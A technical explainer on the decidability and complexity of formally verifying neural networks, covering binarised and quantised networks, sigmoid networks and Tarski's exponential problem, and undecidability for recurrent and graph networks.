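| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Six clauses express this:

```
  (¬q ∨ p1 ∨ ¬p2) ∧ (¬q ∨ p1 ∨ p3)  ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬p2 ∨ p3)
∧ (q ∨ ¬p1 ∨ p2)  ∧ (q ∨ ¬p1 ∨ ¬p3) ∧ (q ∨ p2 ∨ ¬p3)
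```

The first line means that if q is true, no two of p1, ¬p2 and p3 can both be false. The second means that if any two of them are true, so is q.

Suppose the property is that the output is +1 whenever x1 and x3 are both +1. If N stands for the six clauses, the property is (p1 ∧ p3 ∧ N) ⇒ q, and its negation, the verification query, is p1 ∧ p3 ∧ N ∧ ¬q. The query is unsatisfiable because p1, p3 and ¬q together falsify the clause (q ∨ ¬p1 ∨ ¬p3) in N, so the property is a tautology.

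If k of a unit's n terms are +1, their sum is 2k − n. With bias b, the unit outputs +1 when k is at least (n − b)/2. Trained networks usually also rescale the sum by real numbers, which only moves the threshold. Since the sum is an integer, rounding the threshold up to the next integer changes no output. For example, *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) rounds x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27 to x1 − x2 ≥ −1.

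Listing clauses as above is impractical for large units, since a unit with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10^29 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a *sequential counter*, which adds variables r(i, j) that are true when at least j of the first i literals are true. r(i, j) is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if the i-th literal and r(i − 1, j − 1) are both true. The unit with 100 inputs then needs at most 5,000 extra variables and a similar number of clauses.

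### What SAT solvers have proved about binarised networks

Narodytska and colleagues tested networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 200 units and three of 100. Their formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. For 200 images from each of three datasets, a SAT solver had 300 seconds per image to prove local robustness or find a counterexample. On the standard digits it solved between 180 and 191 of the 200, depending on how much each pixel could change. Digits on a photographic background were harder:

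| Largest change per pixel | Solved, out of 200 | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 138 |
| 3 | 107 | 20 |
| 5 | 104 | 3 |

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the long lists of clauses by extending a SAT solver to work with the counts directly. In the three-input unit above, if the output is −1, only one of the three terms can be +1. If x3 is also +1, the solver immediately infers that x1 is −1 and x2 is +1.

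They also trained networks to be easy to verify, with many weights set to 0 and low thresholds. Penalising high thresholds cut the average solving time for one digit classifier from 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent. They compared their larger networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same architecture (pixel values run from 0 to 1):

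| Images and largest change per pixel | Time per image, binarised | Time per image, real-valued | Correct and proved robust, binarised | Correct and proved robust, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 157 s | 92% | 96% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 204 s | 78% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 366 s | 30% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 422 s | 23% | 20% |

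In the second row, the verifier for the real-valued network timed out on 24 percent of the images, which lowered its score. The loss of accuracy from binarisation is clearest in the third row, where the binarised network classified only 47 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, against 61 percent for the real-valued one.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that also handles counts directly and writes a proof for a separate program to check. They tested it on 960 robustness queries, 125 of them unsatisfiable, from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019). The new solver refuted all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. CaDiCaL, given the same queries encoded as ordinary clauses, refuted 77.

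When there are finitely many inputs, the counterexamples can also be counted. Yang and colleagues estimate their number by adding random constraints that each rule out about half of them. Once few enough remain to list, they count those and double the result once for each constraint added. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 queries. Each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80 percent.

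*Logic gate networks* are even closer to propositional logic, because each unit is a Boolean gate with two inputs, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained small ones, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, on data about credit, income, law school and criminal justice. They checked a fairness property for all possible people, not just those in the data: if the network is sufficiently confident about someone, changing only that person's gender or ethnicity does not change the label. The query contains two copies of the network, one for each version of the person. Within eight hours per model, a SAT solver determined how much confidence was sufficient for every model except those trained on the credit data with more than 100 gates per layer.

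Verification remains hard in the worst case even when each unit has only two possible values. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove that deciding whether a binarised network can produce a given output is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. A single unit with a bias of 2 can represent a clause with three literals, because it outputs −1 only if all three are −1. The inputs are already +1 or −1, so the proof does not need the extra outputs that excluded 0.5 for ReLU networks.

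They also find an easy case, in which an attacker covers a rectangle of the image with a single colour c. As c increases, each unit in the first hidden layer changes its output at most once, and the later layers depend only on those outputs. With 200 units in that first layer, there are at most 201 ranges of c to check for each position of the rectangle.

### Encoding ordinary numbers bit by bit

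Binarised networks are rare in practice. A more common way to save memory and energy is to *quantise* a network, which means storing its numbers as integers of, say, 4 to 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a unit in such a network as three steps:

1. Compute the weighted sum in whole numbers. With inputs 6 and 7 and weights 3 and 5, this is 53, or 110101 in binary.
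2. Drop a fixed number of final bits, which divides by a power of 2 and rounds down. Dropping two bits leaves 1101, or 13.
3. Replace negative results with 0, and results above the maximum with the maximum. For a 4-bit output the maximum is 15, so 13 stays as it is.

One Boolean variable per bit is enough to describe all of this. In binary addition, the carry from a column is 1 when at least two of the two digits and the incoming carry are 1, which is the same kind of count as in the three-input unit. Multiplying by a fixed weight takes only shifts and additions; for example, 5x = 4x + x. SMT solvers for *bit-vectors* (numbers with a fixed number of bits) can translate these operations into clauses and pass them to a SAT solver.

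Linear programming works well for ReLU networks but is of little use once they are quantized. A ReLU has two linear pieces, while rounding turns its graph into a staircase with up to 256 steps for an 8-bit output. A solver that split each unit into linear cases would have to consider every step.

Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller by first using bound propagation to remove cases that could not occur. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. These are the shares of robustness queries that the solver answered:

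| Largest change per pixel | Earlier encoding | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% |
| 4 | 1% | 56% |

### When exact arithmetic is harder than real arithmetic

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks can be *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

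The theorem assumes that the output condition may apply "and", "or" and "not" to all the bits of a number at once, and that the problem states in binary how many bits each number has. A problem can therefore specify a network with million-bit numbers using only 20 binary digits for the bit count.

The proof starts from propositional formulas with quantifiers, whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete question. For example:

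∀a ∀b ∃c (c is true exactly when a and b differ)

The variables a and b have four combinations of values, so the network uses 4-bit numbers, with one position for each combination. It outputs the fixed patterns 0011 for a and 0101 for b, and takes the pattern for c from its input. The output condition evaluates the formula at every position at once and requires the result 1111. The input 0110 meets this condition, so the quantified formula is true. With k variables after "for all", the numbers have 2^k bits, but the description of the problem stays short.

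Verification can be harder in exact arithmetic than in real arithmetic because a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the problem. Over the reals, a false property of a ReLU network always has a counterexample short enough to check quickly.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the extra difficulty comes from quantisation, since their specification language is only NP-complete on its own. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute it to the specification language instead. They prove these results for deciding whether a counterexample exists:

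| Form of the network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, to be rounded to a given fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, to be rounded to a given floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

Neither explanation seems complete, because in the table the problem becomes harder only when bit-vector conditions are combined with a separately stated format. If the weights are already quantised, they take up as many bits as the inputs do, so a counterexample is never much longer than the network. An 8-bit network therefore stays in the NP-complete case. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps to explain why quantised networks are hard for solvers, but for networks of 4 to 8 bits the staircase is a more likely cause.

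### Finitely many inputs, but too many to try

The same reasoning applies to any network without loops that runs on a real computer. If the input has a fixed size, there are finitely many inputs, so a program can run the network on each one and check the output condition. Verification is then decidable for any activation function, because even a sigmoid is a finite calculation on stored bits.

Loops do not change this if memory is limited. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so a program that has not stopped after 2^b steps must have repeated a state and will run forever. Turing's proof that halting is undecidable requires machines with unlimited memory.

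Decidability in this sense helps little in practice. At a trillion inputs per second, trying all 2^160 possible inputs of an ACAS Xu network would take about 5 × 10^28 years. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction, there are up to 3^784 images, or about 10^374. A SAT solver does not have to try them one by one, because a single clause can rule out huge numbers of inputs. Henzinger and colleagues' solver answered every query of this size about handwritten digits and 87 percent of those about clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) reports this result for quantised networks that take graphs as input.

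Trying every input can work if engineers make the set of inputs small enough. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) trained collision-avoidance networks like those of ACAS Xu and added a first layer that rounds each input to the nearest value in the original lookup table. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, which leaves 860,672 possible inputs.

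Running the larger of the two networks on all the rounded points took 0.87 seconds on one processor core, and the results can be used to check any number of properties. The verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network without rounding. The proof applies only to the system with the rounding layer, which gives the same advice for all situations that round to the same point. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea to whole encounters between aircraft by rounding their positions and motion and working backwards from unsafe states.

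The method depends on having few inputs. Ten more inputs with 41 values each would increase the running time from 0.87 seconds to about 370 million years.

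## Is verification decidable for networks with sigmoid, tanh or softmax?

Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for these networks, at least when they compute with exact real numbers. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax all use the exponential function, and Alfred Tarski asked around 1950 whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with exponentials. The question is still open, although Schanuel's conjecture in number theory implies that such an algorithm exists. A verifier can avoid this open question by tolerating a small error, and verification is then NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks, as it is for ReLU networks.

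### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers covers formulas built from addition, multiplication and order, but not the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), because no such formula describes that curve. *Tarski's exponential function problem* is whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when formulas can also contain e^x. An algorithm would have to determine, for example, that ∃x (e^x = 3x) is true and that ∃x (e^x = 2x) is false.

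Quantifiers can be eliminated from all polynomial formulas, but not from all formulas with exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, cite an old counterexample by William Osgood. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula with exponentials is still equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there is". Angus Macintyre and Wilkie then reduced Tarski's problem to deciding whether an equation such as x·e^y − 3y + e^x = 0 has a real solution.

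Equations are a problem because they require exact equality. Suppose a network computes σ(σ(x)), where σ is the sigmoid. On the input 1, the first unit outputs e/(e + 1), about 0.7311, and the second outputs about 0.675. To check whether the output is at most 0.675, a program can calculate more digits and get 0.67504, which is too large. But if the output were exactly 0.675, the digits would always agree, and the program could keep calculating them forever without settling the question.

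To be sure of stopping, the algorithm needs a proof that the two numbers differ. For one unit this is easy. If σ(1) were a rational number c, then e would equal c/(1 − c), but e is irrational. For two units, we need to know that e^s is irrational, where s = e/(e + 1). A theorem from the 1880s shows that e^a is irrational if a is *algebraic* (a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients) and not 0, but s is not algebraic, so the theorem doesn't apply.

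### From networks to exponentials

Isac and colleagues proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a verification problem. Their networks can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation function called NLReLU:

- tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))
- NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm

Verification is decidable for these networks if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentials is decidable.

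One direction is a matter of rewriting. If a sigmoid unit receives x and outputs y, the query can describe it by

(e^x + 1)·y = e^x

Multiplying out the fraction in tanh gives a similar equation. For NLReLU, the query says that e^y = r + 1, where r is the ReLU of x. Suppose we add a sigmoid unit to the end of the maximum network, so that y = σ(max(x1, x2)), and want to prove that y ≤ 0.74 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. If m is the maximum, the new part of the query is

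```
  (e^m + 1)·y = e^m      sigmoid
∧ y > 0.74               negated output condition
```

Together these imply that e^m is greater than 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. But m is at most 1, so e^m is at most 2.72, and the query is unsatisfiable. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle every query of this kind, as well as properties that alternate "for all" and "there is".

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Bollig defines it for n scores as yi = e^(xi) / (e^(x1) + … + e^(xn)). Multiplying out the fraction gives an equation with exponentials, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable for softmax too. Verification is at least as hard for softmax as for sigmoid, because the first output of a two-score softmax is σ(x1 − x2), which becomes a sigmoid unit when the second score is fixed at 0.

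### From exponentials to networks

The other direction assumes a verifier that always halts with the right answer, and uses it to decide formulas with multiplication and exponentials. A network has neither operation built in, since its weighted sums multiply only by fixed numbers. Isac and colleagues derive both from the logarithm.

1. **The logarithm.** For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. For x between 0 and 1, they combine three functions:

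```
  σ⁻¹(x)        =   ln x − ln(1 − x)
− 2·tanh⁻¹(x)   = − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x)
+ NLReLU(x)     =   ln(1 + x)
  ---------------------------------------
  sum           =   ln x
```

For x = 0.5, the three lines are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, and their sum is −0.6931, which is ln 0.5.

A network cannot compute the inverse functions σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ directly, but a query can define them using variables a and b with the constraints σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Any solution has a = σ⁻¹(x) and b = tanh⁻¹(x), so a − 2b + NLReLU(x) equals the logarithm of x.

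2. **Multiplication.** For positive numbers, c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. For example, ln 2 + ln 3 is about 0.693 + 1.099 = 1.792, which is ln 6. Negative numbers and zero need separate cases.

3. **The exponential.** y = e^x is the same statement as x = ln y.

One gap remains, because a verification query can only express whether suitable numbers exist, while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of quantifiers. Wilkie's theorem guarantees an equivalent formula with only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds it. They therefore replace e^x with e^(1/(1 + x²)), for which there is such an algorithm. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding the theory with this function is enough to decide the theory with e^x. The function y = e^(1/(1 + x²)) needs only the operations above: b = x·x, a·(b + 1) = 1 and ln y = a.

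The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use. Tanh is less of a restriction, because sigmoid units can replace it using tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Isac and colleagues planned to remove NLReLU, but no proof without it seems to have appeared, and Bollig's notes from April 2026 still state the theorem with it. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, we therefore know only that verification is decidable if Tarski's theory is. Verification might be decidable even if Tarski's theory is not.

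### Schanuel's conjecture

Stephen Schanuel's conjecture, which first appeared in print in 1966, would settle the matter. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the rule e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

To state it exactly, we need two definitions. Numbers z1, …, zn are *linearly independent* over the rationals if no weighted sum of them with rational weights is 0, unless all the weights are 0. They are *algebraically independent* if no polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 at (z1, …, zn), unless it is the zero polynomial. Schanuel's conjecture is that if z1, …, zn are linearly independent, at least n of the 2n numbers

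z1, …, zn, e^(z1), …, e^(zn)

are algebraically independent. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, point out that the case where all the z's are algebraic is a classical theorem, published by Karl Weierstrass in 1885.

If the conjecture is true, the output σ(σ(1)) of the two sigmoid units never equals a rational threshold, so a program that compares them digit by digit always stops. To see this, take z1 = 1 and z2 = s = e/(e + 1), which are linearly independent because s is irrational. The conjecture then implies that at least two of the numbers 1, s, e and e^s are algebraically independent. The pair cannot include 1, which is rational, and it cannot be s and e, since s is computed from e. It must therefore include e^s, so e^s is irrational, and so is σ(σ(1)).

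In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the conjecture, restricted to real numbers, makes Tarski's theory decidable. Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof, from which we can read off an algorithm. They consider these axioms:

- The usual rules for addition, multiplication and order hold.
- If a formula describes a non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound, the set has a least upper bound.
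- The exponential function is its own derivative, and its value at 0 is 1.

If Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, these axioms prove or disprove every sentence in the language, so a program can decide any sentence by Turing's method of listing all proofs. We could write this program today. Any answer it gave would be correct, because the axioms are true of the real numbers whether or not the conjecture holds. But we don't know whether the program would always halt, and it would be far too slow for practical use.

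Tarski's theory could still be decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is false. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker statement, which says that a program can take any system of n equations in n unknowns with exponentials, along with a further expression g, and compute a positive number η such that g is either exactly 0 or at least η away from 0 at every non-singular solution of the system (one where the equations are not degenerate). Finitely many digits of g's value at such a solution are then enough to test whether it is 0.

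No proof of Schanuel's conjecture seems to have been announced by early December 2026, although AI systems have recently solved several old problems in number theory. In early October, OpenAI released proofs of the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis and of the non-existence of Landau–Siegel zeros, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. Kojelis and Lutz called Schanuel's conjecture a famous unsolved problem in October, and *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) still assumed it without proof in November. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still treated the decidability of the real numbers with exponentials as a conjecture.

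### Why "open" does not mean "undecidable"

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it. Nobody has proved that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable, or that it is undecidable. A proof that it is undecidable would be a surprise, because it would refute Schanuel's conjecture.

Adding the sine function, by contrast, makes the theory of the real numbers undecidable. The smallest positive number whose sine is 0 is π, and a number n is an integer exactly when sin(π·n) = 0. Formulas with sine and multiplication can therefore define the integers, whose theory with addition and multiplication is undecidable.

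This argument does not work with the exponential function, which only rises, whereas sine crosses zero infinitely often. Wilkie's theorem implies that any set of real numbers definable by a formula with exponentials is a finite collection of points and intervals, as in Tarski's original theory, so no such formula can define the integers. This rules out the usual proof of undecidability but does not prove that the theory with exponentials is decidable.

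### One layer of exponentials

Verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, a result that Isac and colleagues credit to Ivanov and colleagues. We can see why from a network with one input and two sigmoid units:

y = σ(2x) − σ(x)

Suppose the property is that y ≤ 0.15 for every x between 0 and 1. If we write u for e^x, then σ(x) = u/(u + 1) and σ(2x) = u²/(u² + 1), because e^(2x) = u². Multiplying out the fractions turns the query into

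1 ≤ u ∧ u ≤ e ∧ 3u³ − 17u² + 23u + 3 < 0

The query now contains the constant e but no exponential function. For positive u, the polynomial is negative only between about 2.786 and 3. Since u is at most e, which is about 2.718, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The property would fail if x could reach 1.05, where u is about 2.86.

In general, each input needs one new variable. If a weight is a fraction such as 2/3, we let u be e^(x/3), so that e^(2x/3) is u². The input condition becomes a condition on products of the new variables, and the output condition becomes a polynomial inequality. Tarski's procedure can then eliminate the variables, leaving comparisons between polynomials in a constant such as e or e^(1/3). These constants are not algebraic, so a polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 at one of them only if all its coefficients are 0. Otherwise, we can always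 find its sign by calculating enough digits.

The method requires separate conditions on the inputs and outputs. A condition such as y ≤ x would mix x with e^x, so the substitution would no longer remove the exponential. The method also fails with a second sigmoid layer, as in σ(σ(x)), where the exponent contains exponentials.

The same substitution works for a ReLU network that uses softmax only at the end. Once we fix the phase of every ReLU, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the problem is the same as with one hidden layer. A program can therefore decide, for example, whether such a classifier always gives a label a probability of at least 0.9. For robustness, we can usually leave softmax out, because the label with the highest score also has the highest probability. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder because they apply softmax in successive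 layers.

### Allowing a small error

Exact equality causes trouble only if the verifier has to distinguish between a property that barely holds and one that barely fails. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed in 2012 not to require this. Their procedure takes a query and a tolerance δ, a positive number, and returns one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the query has no solution.
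- "δ-satisfiable" means that the query has a solution after we loosen each of its constraints by δ.

If both are true, the procedure may give either answer. *Delta-decidability* is the theorem that such a procedure exists and always halts if every variable has lower and upper bounds. It covers any function that a program can compute to arbitrary precision, including the exponential function and even sine.

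Take the maximum network with a sigmoid at the end and the property y ≤ 0.7311, again with inputs between 0 and 1. The largest output is σ(1), or about 0.73106. The property is therefore true, but the query y > 0.7311 is unsatisfiable by a margin of only about 0.00004. Here is what the tolerance does:

| δ | Loosened query | Does it have a solution? | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | y > 0.7301 | yes, for example (1, 1) | either |
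| 0.0001 | y > 0.7310 | yes, for example (1, 1) | either |
| 0.00001 | y > 0.73109 | no | only "unsatisfiable" |

A simple way to find an answer for δ = 0.001 is to cut the unit square into small squares with sides of 0.004. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the output varies by at most 0.001 within each small square. The program calculates the output at one corner. If it is at most 0.7301, no output in that square can exceed 0.7311, and the program discards the square. Otherwise the corner itself satisfies the loosened query, and the program answers "δ-satisfiable". (A real implementation must also leave room for rounding errors.)

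This takes at most 62,500 squares. For δ = 0.00001 it would take 625 million, so practical tools use bound propagation to discard large regions at once.

This error cannot produce a false proof of safety, because "unsatisfiable" still proves the property exactly as written. A "δ-satisfiable" result may be a false alarm, but an engineer might reasonably treat it as a failure anyway, since a network that comes within δ of breaking its output condition has little margin.

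However, some true properties have no margin. The original maximum network satisfies y ≤ 1, but its largest output is exactly 1. The loosened query y > 1 − δ therefore has a solution however small the tolerance δ is, so the procedure never has to answer "unsatisfiable". The exact methods for ReLU networks prove this property easily.

For a property of the form y ≤ c on a box of inputs, ties like this are the only obstacle. A verifier can repeat the procedure with ever smaller tolerances while running the network on ever finer grids of inputs. If the largest output is below c, it eventually proves the property. If the largest output is above c, it eventually finds a counterexample, because outputs near the worst input are also above c. It runs forever only if the largest output is exactly c. The proof by Isac and colleagues depends on conditions that must hold exactly, such as σ(a) = x and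 tanh(b) = x.

### How hard the approximate problem is

Delta-decidability guarantees an answer but does not limit how long it takes to find. To address running time, Isac and colleagues consider *reachability*, the problem of finding a network's largest or smallest output over a set of inputs. They cite earlier work showing that this problem is NP-complete when the answer may be off by a tolerance ε. The result applies to any *Lipschitz-continuous* activation function, one whose slope stays below some fixed limit, as the sigmoid's does.

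Their own contribution is to turn every query with linear output conditions into a reachability problem. They extend the network until a single output is at least 0 exactly when the whole condition is true:

- For "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", the new output is −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). It is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise.
- For "not a ≥ 0", which means a < 0, the new output is −t − a, where t is an extra input greater than 0 and at most 1. This can be at least 0 for a small enough t exactly when a is negative.

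For instance, to check whether y can lie between 0.2 and 0.3, we set a = y − 0.2 and b = 0.3 − y. The new output is 0 if y = 0.25 and −0.2 if y = 0.5. In the approximate version, we check whether the largest value of the new output is at least −ε. Isac and colleagues note that this allows an error only in the final output, whereas a more natural definition might allow one in every unit.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves a similar result with a different form of tolerance. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. Suppose outputs of 0.75 or more are forbidden for the maximum network with a sigmoid. The network's largest output is about 0.019 below this threshold. With δ = 0.005 the verifier must answer "no", and with δ = 0.01 it may give either answer. With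 δ = 0.02 it must answer "yes", even though the network never produces a forbidden output.

This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks, even if no layer has more than six units. The proof that it is in NP uses an input with a limited number of digits as a certificate for "yes". A program calculates the network's output on that input with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. In a "yes" case the calculated distance is at most 1.25δ, and in a "no" case it is more than 1.75δ, so the error cannot change the answer. Errors can grow from layer to layer, but the number of extra digits needed to compensate is polynomial in the size of the network.

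The hardness proof uses smooth units to approximate a ReLU network of width 4. In each layer, four units carry values forward almost unchanged, and two more approximate a ReLU. The resulting error is too small, relative to the gap between δ and 2δ, to change the answer. A fast verifier for approximate questions about sigmoid networks could therefore also be used to answer NP-hard questions about ReLU networks quickly.

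The theorem also covers many other common activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, but not softmax or the attention layers of transformers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* lists both among its open problems.

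## For which networks and properties is verification undecidable?

Verification can be undecidable when a network computes with exact numbers and nothing limits the size of its input or the length of its computation. Researchers have proved this for recurrent networks on sequences of any length, graph networks on graphs of any size, transformers on texts of any length, and networks that control a system for an unlimited time. A program can still eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but no program can confirm the safety of every safe network.

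### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. At each step, a layer computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, an output layer turns the hidden state into a number. The weights are the same at every step, so one network can process sequences of any length.

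The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether any input sequence makes the network accept, for example by producing an output of at least 1/2. If "accept" means unsafe behaviour, this is a verification query. Bollig proves that the problem is undecidable even if the hidden layer has only ReLUs and the output is a single sigmoid unit.

The proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946, *Post's correspondence problem*. There are several kinds of tile, each with one word at the top and one at the bottom, and we can use each kind as often as we like. Can we lay tiles in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same word? Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, give this example:

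| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The row 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, because both lines spell aabbaaabb. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether it has a solution. For any program, we can design tiles whose only solutions spell out the program's steps until it halts.

To turn the puzzle into a network, we let each input symbol be a tile. The hidden state stores the top word as a number p and the bottom word as a number q, both starting at 0. Adding a letter to the top word changes p as follows, and q works the same way:

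- For an a, p becomes (1 + p)/4.
- For a b, p becomes (3 + p)/4.

In base 4, this puts the digit 1 or 3 in front of the existing digits. The word aab becomes 0.311 in base 4, which is 53/64. The digits encode the whole word, last letter first, so different words give different numbers.

A tile adds several letters at once, which is still a linear operation. Tile 1 changes p to (53 + p)/64 and q to (5 + q)/16. For the solution above, the hidden state develops like this:

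| Tile | Top word so far | p | Bottom word so far | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | 0.82813 | aa | 0.31250 |
| 3 | aabba | 0.48926 | aabb | 0.95703 |
| 1 | aabbaaab | 0.83577 | aabbaa | 0.37231 |
| 2 | aabbaaabb | 0.95894 | aabbaaabb | 0.95894 |

ReLUs select the update for the current tile. Let t1 be 1 if the current tile is tile 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU((53 + p)/64 − 1 + t1) then returns the new p for tile 1 and 0 for any other tile. The network has one such unit for each tile, and the new p is the sum of their outputs.

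The network outputs σ(p − q), which is 1/2 when p = q. Some sequence therefore produces the output 1/2 if and only if the tiles have a solution, so an algorithm for this version of the emptiness problem would solve Post's problem. Bollig uses the same numbers but treats them as probabilities in a machine with random transitions. To cover networks that accept at 1/2 or above, he sets r = (1 + p − q)/2 and constructs a machine that computes r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if p = q.

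The proof depends on exact arithmetic. Each letter adds two binary digits to p, so a single hidden number provides unlimited memory. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and would start losing the oldest letters after about 26.

Emptiness is decidable if the hidden units are step functions that output only 0 or 1. A network with n such units has at most 2^n hidden states, and a program can compute which of them the network can reach. Emptiness is also decidable for a ReLU hidden layer if the sequence length is limited, because we can copy the layer once for each step and verify the result as an ordinary feed-forward network.

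### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule or a power grid, as its input. Each node's label is a list of numbers. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' labels, and a small ReLU network computes the node's new label from its old one and this sum. After the last layer, a *graph classifier* adds up the labels of all nodes and computes one output for the whole graph. A *node classifier* computes its output from the final label of one chosen node.

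Sälzer and Lange prove that no algorithm can decide whether a graph classifier gives a certain output on some graph, provided that graphs can be any size, nodes can have enough neighbours and labels can contain enough information. Robustness properties that require a certain class to have the highest score are also undecidable.

This proof also uses Post's problem, but the graph now serves as the memory. One chain of nodes spells the top word, one node per letter, and another spells the bottom word. Edges between the chains mark where each tile begins. With extra nodes and labels, checking each node and its neighbours is enough to confirm that the words match and consist of the right tiles.

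The checks are linear inequalities, which ReLUs can test. For x ≤ m, the network computes

ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1))

This is 0 if x ≤ m and positive otherwise. With m = 3, it gives 0 for x = 2, 0.5 for x = 3.5 and 1 for x = 5. To check several conditions, the network adds the results, and the sum is 0 only if every condition holds. The final sum over all nodes is therefore 0 exactly when the graph encodes a solution to the puzzle.

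Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification is decidable under these conditions:

- The network is a node classifier.
- There is a known limit on the number of neighbours a node can have.
- Apart from that limit, the input condition contains only linear constraints on labels within a fixed distance of the chosen node.
- The output condition is a list of linear inequalities joined by "and".

The graph can still have any number of nodes, but in a network with two layers, only nodes within two edges of the chosen node can affect it. We can replace these nodes with a tree rooted at the chosen node, repeating any node that several routes lead to. If each node has at most three neighbours, this tree has at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. There are finitely many such trees, and for each one the graph network becomes an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the labels. An algorithm can verify all of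 these networks in turn.

Verification of node classifiers becomes undecidable again if the input condition can require one node to be connected to every other node, because that node can collect the results of all the local checks, as the final sum does in a graph classifier. Sälzer and Lange leave open whether verification is decidable for conditions between these two cases.

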